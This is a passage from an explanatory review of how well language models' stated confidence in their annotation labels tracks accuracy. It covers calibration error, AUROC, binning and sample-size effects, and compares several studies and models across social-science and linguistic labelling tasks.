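Model A's ECE is 0 because the one confidence value it states equals its accuracy. Model B is right on 95% of the labels it gives a confidence of 0.99 and 60% of those it gives 0.95, so its ECE is 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.133.

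Model B's AUROC is the share of pairs, each made of one correct and one wrong label, in which the correct label has the higher confidence, counting ties as half. Its 845 correct and 155 wrong labels form 130,975 pairs. The correct label has the higher confidence in 79,800 of them and the same confidence in 44,875, so the AUROC is 0.78. Every pair from model A is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5.

Model A scores better on both ECE and the Brier score, but only model B's stated confidence helps the team decide which labels to check. Suppose the team can have people check 300 labels. With model A, they can only choose labels at random, and they will find about 45 of the 150 errors. With model B, they can check the 300 labels with a stated confidence of 0.95, which contain 120 of the 155 errors.

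Model B's numbers are also easy to correct. Once people have checked enough labels to learn that those marked 0.99 are right 95% of the time and those marked 0.95 are right 60% of the time, the team can substitute these values, as in the last column. A similar correction doesn't work for model A, because any rule that replaces 0.85 gives all 1,000 labels the same new number.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports this kind of repair on four models. Their stated confidence had an ECE between 0.16 and 0.27. A standard correction, which learns from scored answers how accurate a model is at each level of confidence, reduced the ECE to between 0.005 and 0.032. AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.60 before the correction, and a correction that keeps answers in the same order of confidence can't raise it. The corrected confidence therefore matched accuracy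 closely on average but was still almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Why a low calibration error can mislead

The Brier score reflects both properties, and a standard formula separates them:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

"Reliability" is, confusingly, a measure of error, the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Resolution is the average squared distance between the accuracy at each confidence level and the overall accuracy, so it is high when the levels separate good labels from bad. Uncertainty is the overall accuracy times the overall error rate. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0 − 0 + 0.128 for model A. For model B it is 0.038 − 0.026 + 0.131, so the reliability error adds more to the total than resolution subtracts.

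Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, applied this formula to small models from the Qwen family. On 842 trivia and maths questions, of which the models got 28% right, calibrated stated confidence had a clearly better ECE than repeat agreement (0.037 against 0.070). But its resolution was half as high (0.032 against 0.064), and its Brier score was worse (0.171 against 0.147). In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, the calibrated numbers never rose above 0.5 and stayed near the overall success rate, like the forecaster who gives the same 30% every morning.

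Training a model for calibration can have the same result. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with a reward for correct answers minus a Brier penalty. ECE fell during training, but AUROC didn't improve, because the model kept using a few high values and only changed how often it used each. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

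Changing the answer format can also improve calibration while worsening ranking. In *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, Cook and Song (2026) had open models sort texts into categories and state their confidence either as a percentage or on a five-step scale from "not at all confident" to "completely confident". Averaged over nine models and five datasets, with the label written first, the verbal scale had a lower ECE (0.150 against 0.212) but also a lower AUROC (0.636 against 0.658). Cook and Song attribute the weaker ranking to the scale having only five steps. The better calibration is probably due in part to the numbers they chose for those steps, since they counted "very confident" as 80%, which is not far from the models' average accuracy of 72%.

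### A looser meaning of "calibrated"

Annotation papers often use "calibrated" in a weaker sense than the one defined above. Gligorić and colleagues, for instance, call GPT-4o's scores calibrated, "meaning that higher confidence scores correspond to higher accuracy". This weaker sense is enough for their method because the method learns the size of the errors from human labels.

Model B is calibrated in this loose sense, since its accuracy rises from 60% to 95% as its confidence rises from 0.95 to 0.99. A reader who took "calibrated" in the strict sense would expect about 15 errors among the 300 labels with a confidence of 0.95, but there are 120.

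Accuracy that rises with stated confidence doesn't guarantee a useful ranking either. Suppose a model states 0.95 for 990 labels, of which 85% are right, and 0.60 for the remaining 10, of which 3 are right. The line on a chart of accuracy against confidence climbs steeply, but the AUROC is only 0.52 because nearly all the errors are among the 990 labels with the same stated confidence. Such a chart is hard to interpret without the number of labels at each point.

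### Rejecting the least confident labels

An accuracy-rejection curve shows how much accuracy a team would gain by setting aside the labels with the lowest confidence. The horizontal axis is the share of labels removed, starting with the least confident, and the vertical axis is the accuracy of those that remain. The curve is flat if confidence carries no information, as with model A, and climbs quickly if the errors are concentrated among the low-confidence labels.

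Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) uses a similar measure, the average error rate as answers are added from most to least confident. Like AUROC, both measures use only the ranking of the confidence scores. But they also depend heavily on overall accuracy, which AUROC does not, so a model with few errors can score well even if its confidence ranks answers poorly.

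Model B's curve has only two points: accuracy is 84.5% with nothing rejected and 95% with 30% rejected. A team that would be satisfied with 90% can't set a threshold to get it, because the 300 labels at 0.95 are either all kept or all rejected. This problem with coarse scores is common. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that most of the scores it collected fell on two or three values, such as 95 and 100 on a scale from 0 to 100.

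Coarse scores also make the curve ambiguous. A straight line between model B's two points suggests an accuracy of about 89.8% with 15% of labels rejected, but no threshold produces that result. Rejecting a random half of the labels scored 0.95 would leave an accuracy of 88.8%, so the line overstates accuracy even then. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé) recommends drawing the curve in steps. In that paper, one model used only eight values on a whole dataset.

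AUROC doesn't reveal this, since model B reaches 0.78 with only one usable threshold. For such reasons, *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* treats the diversity of the scores as a separate criterion. Diversity alone is weak evidence of reliability, though, because a model that wrote random numbers would also produce diverse scores.

### How bins change the result

ECE depends on where the bins begin and end. Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.92 for 500 labels, all of them right, and 0.98 for another 500, of which 90% are right. A single bin from 0.9 to 1.0 has an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 95%, so the ECE is 0. If the two values are in separate bins, the ECE is 0.08. The wide bin also hides that the model is more confident in the less accurate group, which results in an AUROC of 0.24.

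The choice of bins can greatly affect ECE. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) compared Jev, a commercial classifier that returns finely graded probabilities, with language models that state their confidence. With 15 bins of equal width, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had a median ECE of 0.075 and Jev had 0.157. With 15 bins holding equal numbers of labels, Sonnet 5 lost its advantage, with 0.156 to Jev's 0.154. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rose from 0.073 to 0.123. The study concludes that part of the language models' lead came from confidence values concentrated on a few round numbers.

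Other comparisons are more reliable. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports ECE values from 0.133 to 0.156 for a model called Laya under five binning rules, but two corrected versions of its scores had lower ECE than the original under every rule, and their ranking never changed. A difference of 0.02 between two models could easily come from the choice of bins, so a difference that holds under several binning rules is better evidence. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no estimator can be relied on to converge to the true error without some assumption about the data, so a better estimator would not remove the problem entirely.

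### Small samples

With few labels, ECE comes out too high. Even a perfectly calibrated model will be right more or less often than its stated confidence implies in any given sample, and because the formula takes absolute values, these chance gaps add up instead of cancelling. If model A had labelled only 100 texts, its ECE would average about 0.03, although the true value is 0. If a calibrated model of similar accuracy spread its 100 labels evenly over ten bins, the average would be about 0.09. As *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (2021) explains, the noise in a bin shrinks with the square root of the number of labels in it, so halving the noise takes four times as many labels.

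*The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured how sample size affects expected calibration error (ECE) by drawing samples from a dataset of 771 items. The average ECE was 0.263 with 50 items and 0.240 with 500. Its standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.008, but the second figure understates how much ECE would vary across independent samples, because two sets of 500 drawn from the same 771 items usually share most of their items.

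The overestimate in ECE would matter less if it were the same for every model. According to the 2021 work on histogram binning, the noise is very unlikely to favour some methods over others, but the overestimate can differ between models according to *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019). This second point seems more relevant to stated confidence, because a model that puts nearly all its labels in one or two bins accumulates less noise than one whose scores spread over ten. Coarse scores therefore get a slightly lower ECE without being better calibrated. Using fewer bins helps when labels are scarce, and *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the best number of bins grows with the sample.

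The precision of an AUROC estimate usually depends mainly on the number of wrong labels. If a model gets 190 of 200 labels right, there are only ten errors, and moving one of them from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top changes the AUROC by about 0.1.

### Rare categories and easy tasks

An average over all labels can hide a category that the model handles badly. Suppose a model labels 1,000 messages as "threat" or "no threat" and states a confidence of 0.95 for every label. It is right on 930 of the 960 messages it labels "no threat" and on 20 of the 40 it labels "threat". Its overall accuracy is 95% and its ECE is 0, yet half of its "threat" labels, presumably the ones people care about, are wrong.

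*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) found a milder case of this in a model that sorts requests in Portuguese. After correction, the model's ECE was 0.045 overall but 0.312 for requests about dates and times. According to the study, small groups inflate ECE, but probably not enough to explain a gap this large.

High accuracy can make uninformative confidence look good. A model that always states 0.95 and is right 98% of the time has an ECE of 0.03 and a Brier score of 0.02, both far better than model B's. Yet because its confidence never changes, it can't help separate right annotations from wrong ones. It is fairer to compare a Brier score with accuracy times error rate, which is the score the model would get by always stating its actual accuracy. Here that is also 0.02.

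AUROC has the opposite weakness because it ignores how common errors are. Suppose a threshold flags 80% of a model's wrong labels and 10% of its correct ones. If 300 of 1,000 labels are wrong, people check 310 labels, of which 77% are errors. If only 20 are wrong, they check 114 labels, of which 14% are errors. The AUROC can be 0.85 in both cases, but in the second, people spend most of their time checking correct labels. When errors are rare, it is more useful to report the share of flagged labels that are wrong and the share of all errors that are flagged.

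### Which measure answers which question

When a team accepts only labels above a confidence threshold, the share of accepted labels that are wrong is the error rate above that threshold. If confidence is calibrated there, this error rate equals one minus the average confidence of the accepted labels. For model B with a threshold of 0.99, that calculation gives an error rate of 1%, but the actual rate is 5%. Overall ECE is a poor guide to the error rate among accepted labels because it also includes the rejected ones. The safest way to estimate that rate is to have people check a random sample of the accepted labels.

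Only the ranking of confidence scores matters for deciding which labels to check first. AUROC summarizes that ranking, but Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Confidence Evaluation Measures in Zero-Shot CSS Classification*, proposed a measure closer to the work of checking labels. They sort labels from least to most confident and plot the share of all errors found against the share of labels checked. In one of their tests, with a score that combined the token probabilities of several models, checking the bottom 20% of labels found about half of the errors. They report the area under this curve, which is 0.5 for a random order. Even a perfect order can't reach 1, because the errors still have to be checked one by one. With an error rate of e, the maximum is 1 − e/2, or 0.8 if 40% of the labels are wrong. An area of 0.7 is therefore closer to the maximum on a task with many errors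 than on a task with few.

Researchers who want to know how common a category is need confidence that is calibrated for each category. Card and Smith (2018), in *The Importance of Calibration for Estimating Proportions from Annotations*, compared counting a classifier's labels with averaging its probabilities. Suppose model A labels 400 requests "polite" and 600 "impolite", each with 85% confidence. Counting gives 40% polite. Averaging gives 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 43%, which is correct if both labels are right 85% of the time. But if all 150 errors are polite requests that the model called impolite, the true share is 55%, and model A's ECE is still 0. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, use a stricter definition of calibration, which requires the probability of every category to match how often that category occurs. Model A would not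 meet that definition in this case.

Card and Smith trained ordinary statistical classifiers, not language models, on texts from one period and estimated the proportions of each label in texts from a later one. On news articles and product reviews that people had judged, choosing the classifier for its calibration gave the best estimates on average. Counting the classifier's labels did worse on average than assuming that the old proportions still held. But when researchers can sample from the texts they want to describe, Card and Smith recommend having people label a few hundred at random and reporting the proportions in that sample. In their simulation, this was more accurate than averaging the classifier's probabilities at every sample size they tried.

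## Whether high stated confidence picks out correct labels

Researchers test whether high stated confidence goes with correct labels by having a model label texts that people have already labelled and state its confidence in each label. They then compare the model's labels with the human ones. In most of these tests, accuracy rises with stated confidence, but often only a little, and in some it stays flat or falls.

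### Two early tests with different results

In *CoAnnotating*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on six datasets. The model sorted news items by topic and questions by the kind of answer they call for. It judged whether two sentences paraphrase each other and whether a word changes meaning between two tweets. It also labeled a tweet's stance on abortion and looked for early signs that an online conversation is going wrong. The researchers used about 1,000 texts from each of the larger datasets.

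The researchers asked the model for each label in seven wordings, some leading. In one, for example, they claimed that two sentences were paraphrases and asked whether the model agreed. They also asked for a confidence score between 0 and 1 with every prompt. For each text, they averaged the scores and used the majority label. They then raised a confidence threshold step by step and measured how many of the labels above it matched the human labels.

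In AG News, a collection of news items, 94.3% of the labels had a confidence between 0.8 and 1, so the score did little to separate correct labels from incorrect ones. Suppose 850 of 1,000 such labels are correct. Only 57 have a confidence below 0.8. Even if all 57 were wrong, setting them aside would raise accuracy from 85% to about 90% and leave 93 errors among the accepted labels. A threshold above 0.8 could do better, but Li and colleagues found only a weak separation.

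On the MRPC paraphrase task, labels with higher confidence matched the human labels less often, so keeping only the confident labels would have selected the worse ones. The researchers still call the scores "generally well-calibrated but not always reliable", which fits results that varied from task to task.

The averaging may have made the scores look worse than they were. If four prompts return "paraphrase" and three return "not paraphrase", each with a confidence of 0.9, the average is 0.9, even though the majority label won by a single vote. The average includes confidence in both labels, not just the one the researchers scored.

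In 2024, Gligorić and colleagues got better results from GPT-4o, whose accuracy rose with its stated confidence in all three tasks they gave it. They used their two-step prompt to have it label the politeness requests, 2,300 news headlines by their stance on whether global warming is a serious concern, and 2,000 news articles as left, centre or right.

GPT-4o's stated confidence helped pick out correct labels even though many of its labels were wrong. Cohen's kappa with the human labels was 0.39 for politeness, 0.57 for stance and 0.43 for political leaning. Confidence scores can still be useful when kappa is low, because kappa depends on how many errors there are, while the scores can help locate them. GPT-4o's scores were also more spread out than GPT-3.5's and were seldom 100%. Part of that spread may reflect how polite the text was rather than confidence in the label.

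GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are several generations old, so these results are mainly useful now as examples of how stated confidence can succeed and fail.

### What a threshold curve leaves out

Gligorić and colleagues present their result as a curve of the accuracy of all labels above each confidence threshold. A team that plans to accept everything above a threshold needs exactly this figure. It isn't a test of calibration, though, and it can hide places where confidence points the wrong way. Suppose a model spreads 1,000 labels evenly over four values:

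| Stated confidence | Labels | Correct at this value | Correct at this value or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 250 | 50% | 67.5% |
| 0.7 | 250 | 70% | 73.3% |
| 0.8 | 250 | 60% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 250 | 90% | 90% |

The figures in the last column rise at every step, even though the labels at 0.8 are less accurate than those at 0.7, because the highly accurate labels at 0.9 raise the figure for every lower threshold.

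The curve can also make a model look better calibrated than it is. At a threshold of 0.7, the accepted labels have an average confidence of 0.8 but an accuracy of 73.3%, so the model is overconfident by almost seven percentage points. Comparing the accuracy with the threshold hides this, because 73.3% is slightly above 70%.

Gligorić and colleagues compared the average confidence of headline labels that matched the human labels with that of labels that didn't. The difference was highly significant (t = 9.08), but with 2,300 headlines, even a weak relationship produces a large t-statistic. If about three quarters of the labels matched and the confidence scores in both groups were normally distributed with equal variance, this t-statistic corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.62.

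This conversion is rough because real confidence scores cluster on round numbers. The result is close to the values that Cook and Song found for open models and that Xiong and colleagues found for GPT-4.

Under the same assumptions, people who checked the 30% of headlines with the lowest stated confidence would find about 42% of the errors, compared with 30% if they picked headlines at random. This would save some work, but the unchecked labels would still be only about 79% accurate, compared with 75% for the full set before checking.

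The researchers' own robustness check also shows that statistical significance proves little here. They added random noise to the confidence scores, with a standard deviation of about 0.45 on a 0-to-1 scale, and the difference between matching and non-matching labels remained highly significant (t = 5.53).

### Thirty-seven tasks

Those results cover only three tasks, and a much larger study had less favourable results. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 annotation tasks from published social science with 18 models. The smallest model had about 1 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, and the strongest models included GPT-4o. The texts ranged from party manifestos and hate speech on Twitter to Reddit jokes and essays that eleven-year-olds wrote in 1969. The researchers asked for confidence in nearly the same way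 as Gligorić and colleagues, with a second prompt that named the label the model had just chosen. For political advertisements, for instance, they asked how likely it was that the tone matched that label.

The study concludes that stated confidence and accuracy were "not very well calibrated". GPT-4o was more accurate than the average of the 18 models on most tasks, and it was generally more confident. The commentary on the plots doesn't count the tasks on which accuracy rose with confidence, stayed flat or fell, so the study doesn't report how often higher stated confidence went with higher accuracy.

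This conclusion conflicts less with the earlier one than the wording suggests. The 37 tasks include politeness, stance on global warming and the political leaning of news articles, all from the same collections that Gligorić and colleagues used. Both groups tested GPT-4o and plotted the accuracy of labels above a confidence threshold. Gligorić and colleagues use "calibrated" in its looser sense, which a rising curve satisfies. Baumann and colleagues don't define the word where they discuss their plots, but accuracy can rise with the threshold and still be well below the stated probabilities. The negative conclusion deserves more weight for readers who want to know whether the numbers can be taken literally, and matters less for those who only need a rough order in which to check labels.

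The average over 18 models is also hard to apply to any one of them. If the small models are both less accurate and more confident than the large ones, the pooled curve can be flat even though confidence ranks each model's labels reasonably well. The plots for GPT-4o avoid this problem, and in them confidence appears to track accuracy more closely on most tasks.

In some tasks the confidence scores formed two clusters, one high and one low, so the models used more than one part of the scale. Baumann and colleagues interpret the two clusters as a sign that models distinguish uncertain labels from confident ones. Only a comparison with the human labels can show whether the labels in the low cluster are wrong more often.

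### Tests on newer models

*Beyond Hard Labels* avoids two weaknesses of the earlier tests. It prompts the model for the probability that each category is "the appropriate classification", so the model should be less likely to report a degree rather than a probability. It also compares confidence with human judgments separately for each label the model chose, so an easy category cannot make the score falsely appear useful.

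The study used 3,575 news sentences. Five expert annotators had judged each one to be factual, an expression of the writer's opinion, or a mixture. GPT-5.6 Luna from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic and the open model Qwen3-32B, all with extended reasoning switched off, gave a probability for each category. The category each model rated most probable matched the annotators' most common choice for 66.8% of sentences with GPT-5.6 Luna, 71.1% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 62.7% with Qwen3-32B.

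For all three models, a higher probability on "factual" or "writer opinion" generally went with a larger share of annotators choosing that label. There was no such trend for "mixed", which was the annotators' most common choice for 1,043 of the sentences. A likely reason is that "mixed" lies between the other two labels, so slight disagreements about how much opinion makes a sentence "mixed" will lead some annotators to choose "factual" and others "writer opinion". A model can assign a high probability to a sentence containing both fact and opinion without predicting where annotators draw those lines. If a team applied one threshold to all three labels, the "mixed" labels that passed would probably be no better than the ones that didn't.

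The same study found weaker evidence on hate speech, using comments from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. It compared the model's probabilities with the distribution of human votes using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The full probabilities were closer to the votes than the label alone was, but for GPT-5.6 Luna the divergence fell only from 0.293 to 0.268, compared with a fall from 0.294 to 0.157 on the news sentences.

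Neither improvement proves that the model's stated confidence separates doubtful labels from reliable ones. A model that gave its chosen label 80% every time could also match divided human votes more closely than a bare label, which amounts to 100%. The comparison within each label is better evidence because a model that always stated the same confidence would show no trend there. The hate speech results also show that bunching persists in newer models, since GPT-5.6 Luna's probabilities were highly concentrated.

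Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) ran a political science test on far more texts in *JEV versus LLMs*. They had OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and the open model Qwen3.8-27B classify 37,709 incidents from the Global Terrorism Database into nine attack types and write a probability for each type. When the prompt gave only the category names, GPT-6 Luna matched the database's coders on 70.9% of incidents and Qwen on 68.0%.

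GPT-6 Luna had a lower calibration error than the commercial classifier Jev, and Qwen had a higher one. GPT-6 Luna was also better than Qwen at giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones, but it beat Jev at this only when the prompt defined the attack types. Clearer category definitions may therefore make a model's confidence a better sign of which labels are correct, as well as reduce its errors, though one comparison is thin evidence for that. The results don't show that any of the three systems is reliable enough for a team to accept its confident labels unchecked. In most of the study's other tasks, the two language models' confidence scores came from token probabilities, so those results don't bear on stated confidence.

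Some of the errors come from the scoring. Coders could record up to three attack types for an incident, and Denney and DiGiuseppe, following an earlier study, counted an answer as correct only if it matched the first. If gunmen set off a bomb and then opened fire, a model could choose the second type listed, with good reason to be confident, and still be marked wrong. No confidence score could reliably flag such an error, because it depends on the order in which the coders listed the types.

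In a smaller test, reported in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), a model and human annotators judged sets of three items and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. When the model chose 5, it agreed with the annotators 92.8% of the time. When it chose 2 or 3, agreement was no better than chance. Agreement was also about chance when the model chose 4 and the annotators were themselves confident, so the scale in effect only separated 5 from the lower ratings.

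The model gave a 5 to only 69 sets, with agreement on 64 of them (92.8%), so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 97%. The study suggests accepting only the 5s but warns that this would probably favour the easier sets. The accepted judgments would be more accurate, but the sample would be less representative.

These tests used mostly news, social media and political texts, and none used medical records, contracts or court rulings. A team with material these tests didn't cover would need to run its own test.

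### Why the results differ

Some of the variation comes from how researchers asked for confidence. Li and colleagues requested it along with the label and averaged it over seven wordings. Gligorić and colleagues asked for it in a second question, as did Baumann and colleagues. The two studies of newer models asked for a probability for every category. None of these comparisons changes the form of the question while keeping the model and texts the same, so they can't show how much the form matters. It can't explain the contrast between Gligorić and colleagues and Baumann and colleagues, who used almost the same prompt. The range of tasks and models and the meaning of "calibrated" are more likely explanations for that contrast.

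Bunched scores explain the weak result on AG News but not the reversal on the paraphrase task, where accuracy falls as the threshold rises. That can happen only if errors are more common among the labels with higher stated confidence.

A model can be confident in a label that differs from the annotators' when it applies a looser standard than they did. In the paraphrase set, one pair of sentences describes a storm called Henri with winds near 50 mph. The first sentence gives its strength at 5 p.m., and the second adds that by 8 p.m. it was becoming disorganized. The human label is "not paraphrase", but GPT-3.5 called the pair a paraphrase. GPT-3.5's answers for this pair varied across prompts, so its answer was not firm, but the example shows how a model and annotators can differ on what counts as a paraphrase.

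Suppose a model with such a loose standard labels 700 pairs "paraphrase" with a confidence of 0.9 and 300 pairs "not paraphrase" with 0.8. Because it accepts too many pairs as paraphrases, only 65% of the "paraphrase" labels are right, compared with 85% of the "not paraphrase" labels. Overall accuracy is 71%, but a team that keeps only the labels at 0.9 gets 65% accuracy. Li and colleagues don't report accuracy by label, so this is only a possible explanation for their result. If it is right, the remedy is to have people check a sample of each label and set a separate threshold for each.

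Differences in difficulty probably explain much of the positive evidence. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) didn't collect stated confidence, but it measured how 13 models' agreement with people depends on whether people agree with each other. The researchers set aside one of three human annotators and called a text clear if the other two agreed and ambiguous if they didn't. In the political science studies with more reliable human labels, the models' average agreement with the annotator who was set aside was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. A model that can tell which texts are likely to divide people therefore has some information about which of its labels are likely to be wrong.

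A model can recognize perfectly which texts are ambiguous and still state high confidence for most of its wrong labels. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 texts are clear and 200 are ambiguous, and that a model states 0.9 for every clear text and 0.6 for every ambiguous one. If it matches the human label on 89% of the clear texts and 66% of the ambiguous ones, its AUROC is 0.64, about the same as the values measured for real models. It makes 156 errors, 88 of them on clear texts with a stated confidence of 0.9. To detect the errors on clear texts, the model would need some sign that it had misread a text or applied the wrong standard.

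The tests may not show how reliable stated confidence is on the most divisive texts, because researchers often removed those texts beforehand. The politeness data leave out the middle half of the requests. For stance on global warming, Baumann and colleagues kept only texts on which at least five of eight crowd workers chose the same label. A team that labels everything it collects will include the divisive texts, and if a model gives some of them high confidence too, its confident labels will match human judgment less often than these tests suggest.

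## How reliability differs between models, tasks and prompts

Accepting confident labels is justified only if stated confidence is a reliable sign of label quality for the particular model, task and prompt that a team uses. Results from one setting are a poor guide to the next. The clearest evidence comes from *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, which in September 2026 gave 19 language models the same labelling tasks and used the same wording to ask each for its confidence.

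### Nineteen models on the same tasks

The study reused 18 tasks from a 2024 comparison by Ziems and colleagues, with 7,977 texts in total and at most 500 per task. Some tasks label short texts, for example by naming an emotion or spotting misinformation, and others label conversations or whole documents, for example by judging the political leaning of a news article. Each model received the original prompt plus one line asking for a confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers used three tasks as a pilot and based their main comparisons on the other 15. The table gives medians over those 15 tasks for nine of the models.

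| Model | Calibration error (ECE) | Share of labels at 0.9 or higher | Accuracy of those labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 26% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.075 | 10% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.167 | 19% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.189 | 74% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.233 | 71% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 76% | 74% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.312 | 53% | 65% |
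| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 86% | 64% |

A threshold of 0.9 therefore gives very different results with different models. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a team would accept most of the labels on a typical task, and more than a third of those would be wrong. With Sonnet 5, nearly all the accepted labels would be right, but people would have to check about 90% of the texts.

All 19 models were overconfident on the pilot tasks. The researchers fitted a correction to each model's stated confidence on these tasks, and the best correction always pulled it toward 50%. The correction would lower a stated 95% to about 59% for Llama 4 Scout, but only to about 89% for Fable 5.1. DeepSeek V3.2 returned a negative number for 55% of the texts, apparently to decline to give an estimate, so its calibration error (0.194) covers only the remaining texts.

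More accurate models tended to be better calibrated. The study measures accuracy with macro-F1, which gives rare and common categories equal weight. Calculated from its results, the rank correlation between high median macro-F1 and low median calibration error is roughly 0.6. Part of this correlation arises because calibration error measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. If every model stated 90% confidence in every annotation and none was more than 90% accurate, the most accurate model would have the smallest error.

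The exceptions are large enough to matter when choosing a model. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest median macro-F1, 0.67, but nearly three times the calibration error of Opus 5. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna had almost the same macro-F1, about 0.60 and 0.58, but Luna's calibration error was twice that of Haiku 4.5.

A poorly calibrated model's confidence can still help sort labels by how likely they are to be correct. The study measured the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of labels kept, similar to an accuracy-rejection curve. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest median area, 0.801, against 0.783 for Opus 5, although the two models had similar macro-F1 scores. Opus 5 had a much lower calibration error, but a team that only wants to know which labels to check first would have no obvious reason to prefer it.

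### The same model on different tasks

Calibration varied as much between tasks as between models. The table compares the study's best- and worst-calibrated models on six of the tasks.

| Task | Opus 5: accuracy | Opus 5: ECE | GPT-5.6 Luna: accuracy | GPT-5.6 Luna: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political leaning of news articles | 79% | 0.032 | 67% | 0.301 |
| Politeness | 65% | 0.046 | 61% | 0.365 |
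| Emotion | 62% | 0.137 | 49% | 0.386 |
| Whether a conversation will turn toxic | 61% | 0.073 | 60% | 0.268 |
| Features of Indian English | 45% | 0.272 | 43% | 0.377 |
| Empathy in peer support | 39% | 0.514 | 37% | 0.615 |

These figures also give a rough estimate of each model's average confidence. If a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence is its accuracy plus its calibration error. For Luna, that gives averages between 81% and 99% on these six tasks, while its accuracy ranged from 37% to 67%. Its estimated confidence was highest on empathy, the task with its lowest accuracy.

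Opus 5 adjusted its confidence better, but not on every task. When it predicted whether a conversation would turn toxic, which is hard, its accuracy was 61%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Its average confidence on that task was at most about 68%, because average confidence and accuracy can't differ by more than the calibration error. Its accuracy on empathy was also close to guessing (33% if the three categories are equally common), but its average confidence was close to 90%. Testing Opus 5 only on politeness and toxicity would not have revealed this overconfidence.

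The study's main subject, the commercial classifier Jev, had the same weakness. Its probabilities show how a single threshold behaves across tasks, although they are not stated confidence. Before the main runs, the researchers set a target for Jev's labels with a confidence of at least 0.9. On the median task, these had to make up at least 15% of all labels and be at least 85% accurate. They made up 38% but were only 81.5% accurate. Their accuracy was 97.5% for figurative language, 61% for toxicity and 38% for empathy, even though 78% of the empathy labels reached the threshold.

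Jev's confidence was still useful for deciding which texts to send to a more expensive model. When the researchers kept Jev's labels with a confidence of 0.8 or higher and had Gemini 3.8 Flash label the remaining texts, median accuracy was 67.4%. Gemini alone reached 67.8%, but the combination cost 56% as much. This is an easier use of a confidence score, because the labels kept from Jev only have to be about as accurate as Gemini's labels for the same texts.

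### Nine linguistic tasks

Linguistic annotation often has stricter categories than politeness or empathy, so the reliability of stated confidence might vary less there. Tichý and colleagues asked for a confidence with each label in their benchmark, which covers 293 runs and 406,783 labels, counting repeats. In their discussion, they compare models by accuracy, price and consistency, but not by calibration error, and they don't test whether the more accurate models were better calibrated. They publish metrics for each run on the project's website and illustrate calibration with two runs, one well calibrated and one overconfident.

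The paper describes the overconfident run as one in which the model could not identify problematic items, but an overconfident model can still give higher confidence to the labels that are more likely to be correct.

The accuracy results suggest that calibration differs between these tasks unless stated confidence also changes a great deal. The open model Qwen3.8 27B was more than 90% accurate at classifying adverbial clauses such as "speaking to ABC News". It was only 61% accurate at labeling Old English nouns as singular or plural, although the best models reached about 98%. If Qwen's stated confidence were 90% on both tasks, it would be about right on the first and 29 points too high on the second.

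Any overall ranking of the models by calibration would need care. The benchmark covers 198 of the 432 possible combinations of the 48 models and nine tasks. Only eight models completed every task, so one model's average may come from easier tasks than another's.

Some tasks are also too small to measure calibration well. One has 115 uses of the word "like", which a model must sort into functions such as introducing speech ("the guy was like no no no") or marking a pause. Ten equal bins would hold only 11 or 12 labels each. Even if a model's true accuracy in a bin were exactly 90%, the observed accuracy would typically differ from it by about nine percentage points. The best models were about 95% accurate on this task, so each made about six errors, too few to judge well whether wrong labels get lower confidence. Tichý and colleagues tested two of the strongest models, Claude Fable 5.1 and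 GPT-6 Astra, only on this task because of the models' price. The tasks on early modern spelling (7,489 words) and eighteenth-century grammar (5,681) allow much better estimates.

### Why models overstate their confidence

Researchers have proposed several causes of overconfidence, and most of the evidence for them comes from factual questions.

Training on human feedback is often suspected of making models overstate their confidence. If the people who rate answers prefer ones that sound sure, training will reward a model for sounding sure. Such training can distort token probabilities, but Tian and colleagues' results on factual questions suggest that it doesn't always distort stated confidence as much.

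For labels, the evidence is only indirect. The 19 models in the decision-model evaluation were finished products, and testing this cause would require comparing the same model before and after the feedback stage. Their calibration error varied fivefold, which suggests that training a model as a chat assistant doesn't have to make it badly overconfident. One speculation in the study is that companies increasingly reward accurate self-assessment in the later stages of training. That might explain why three Claude models did best, though Haiku 4.5 comes from the same company and had more than twice their calibration error.

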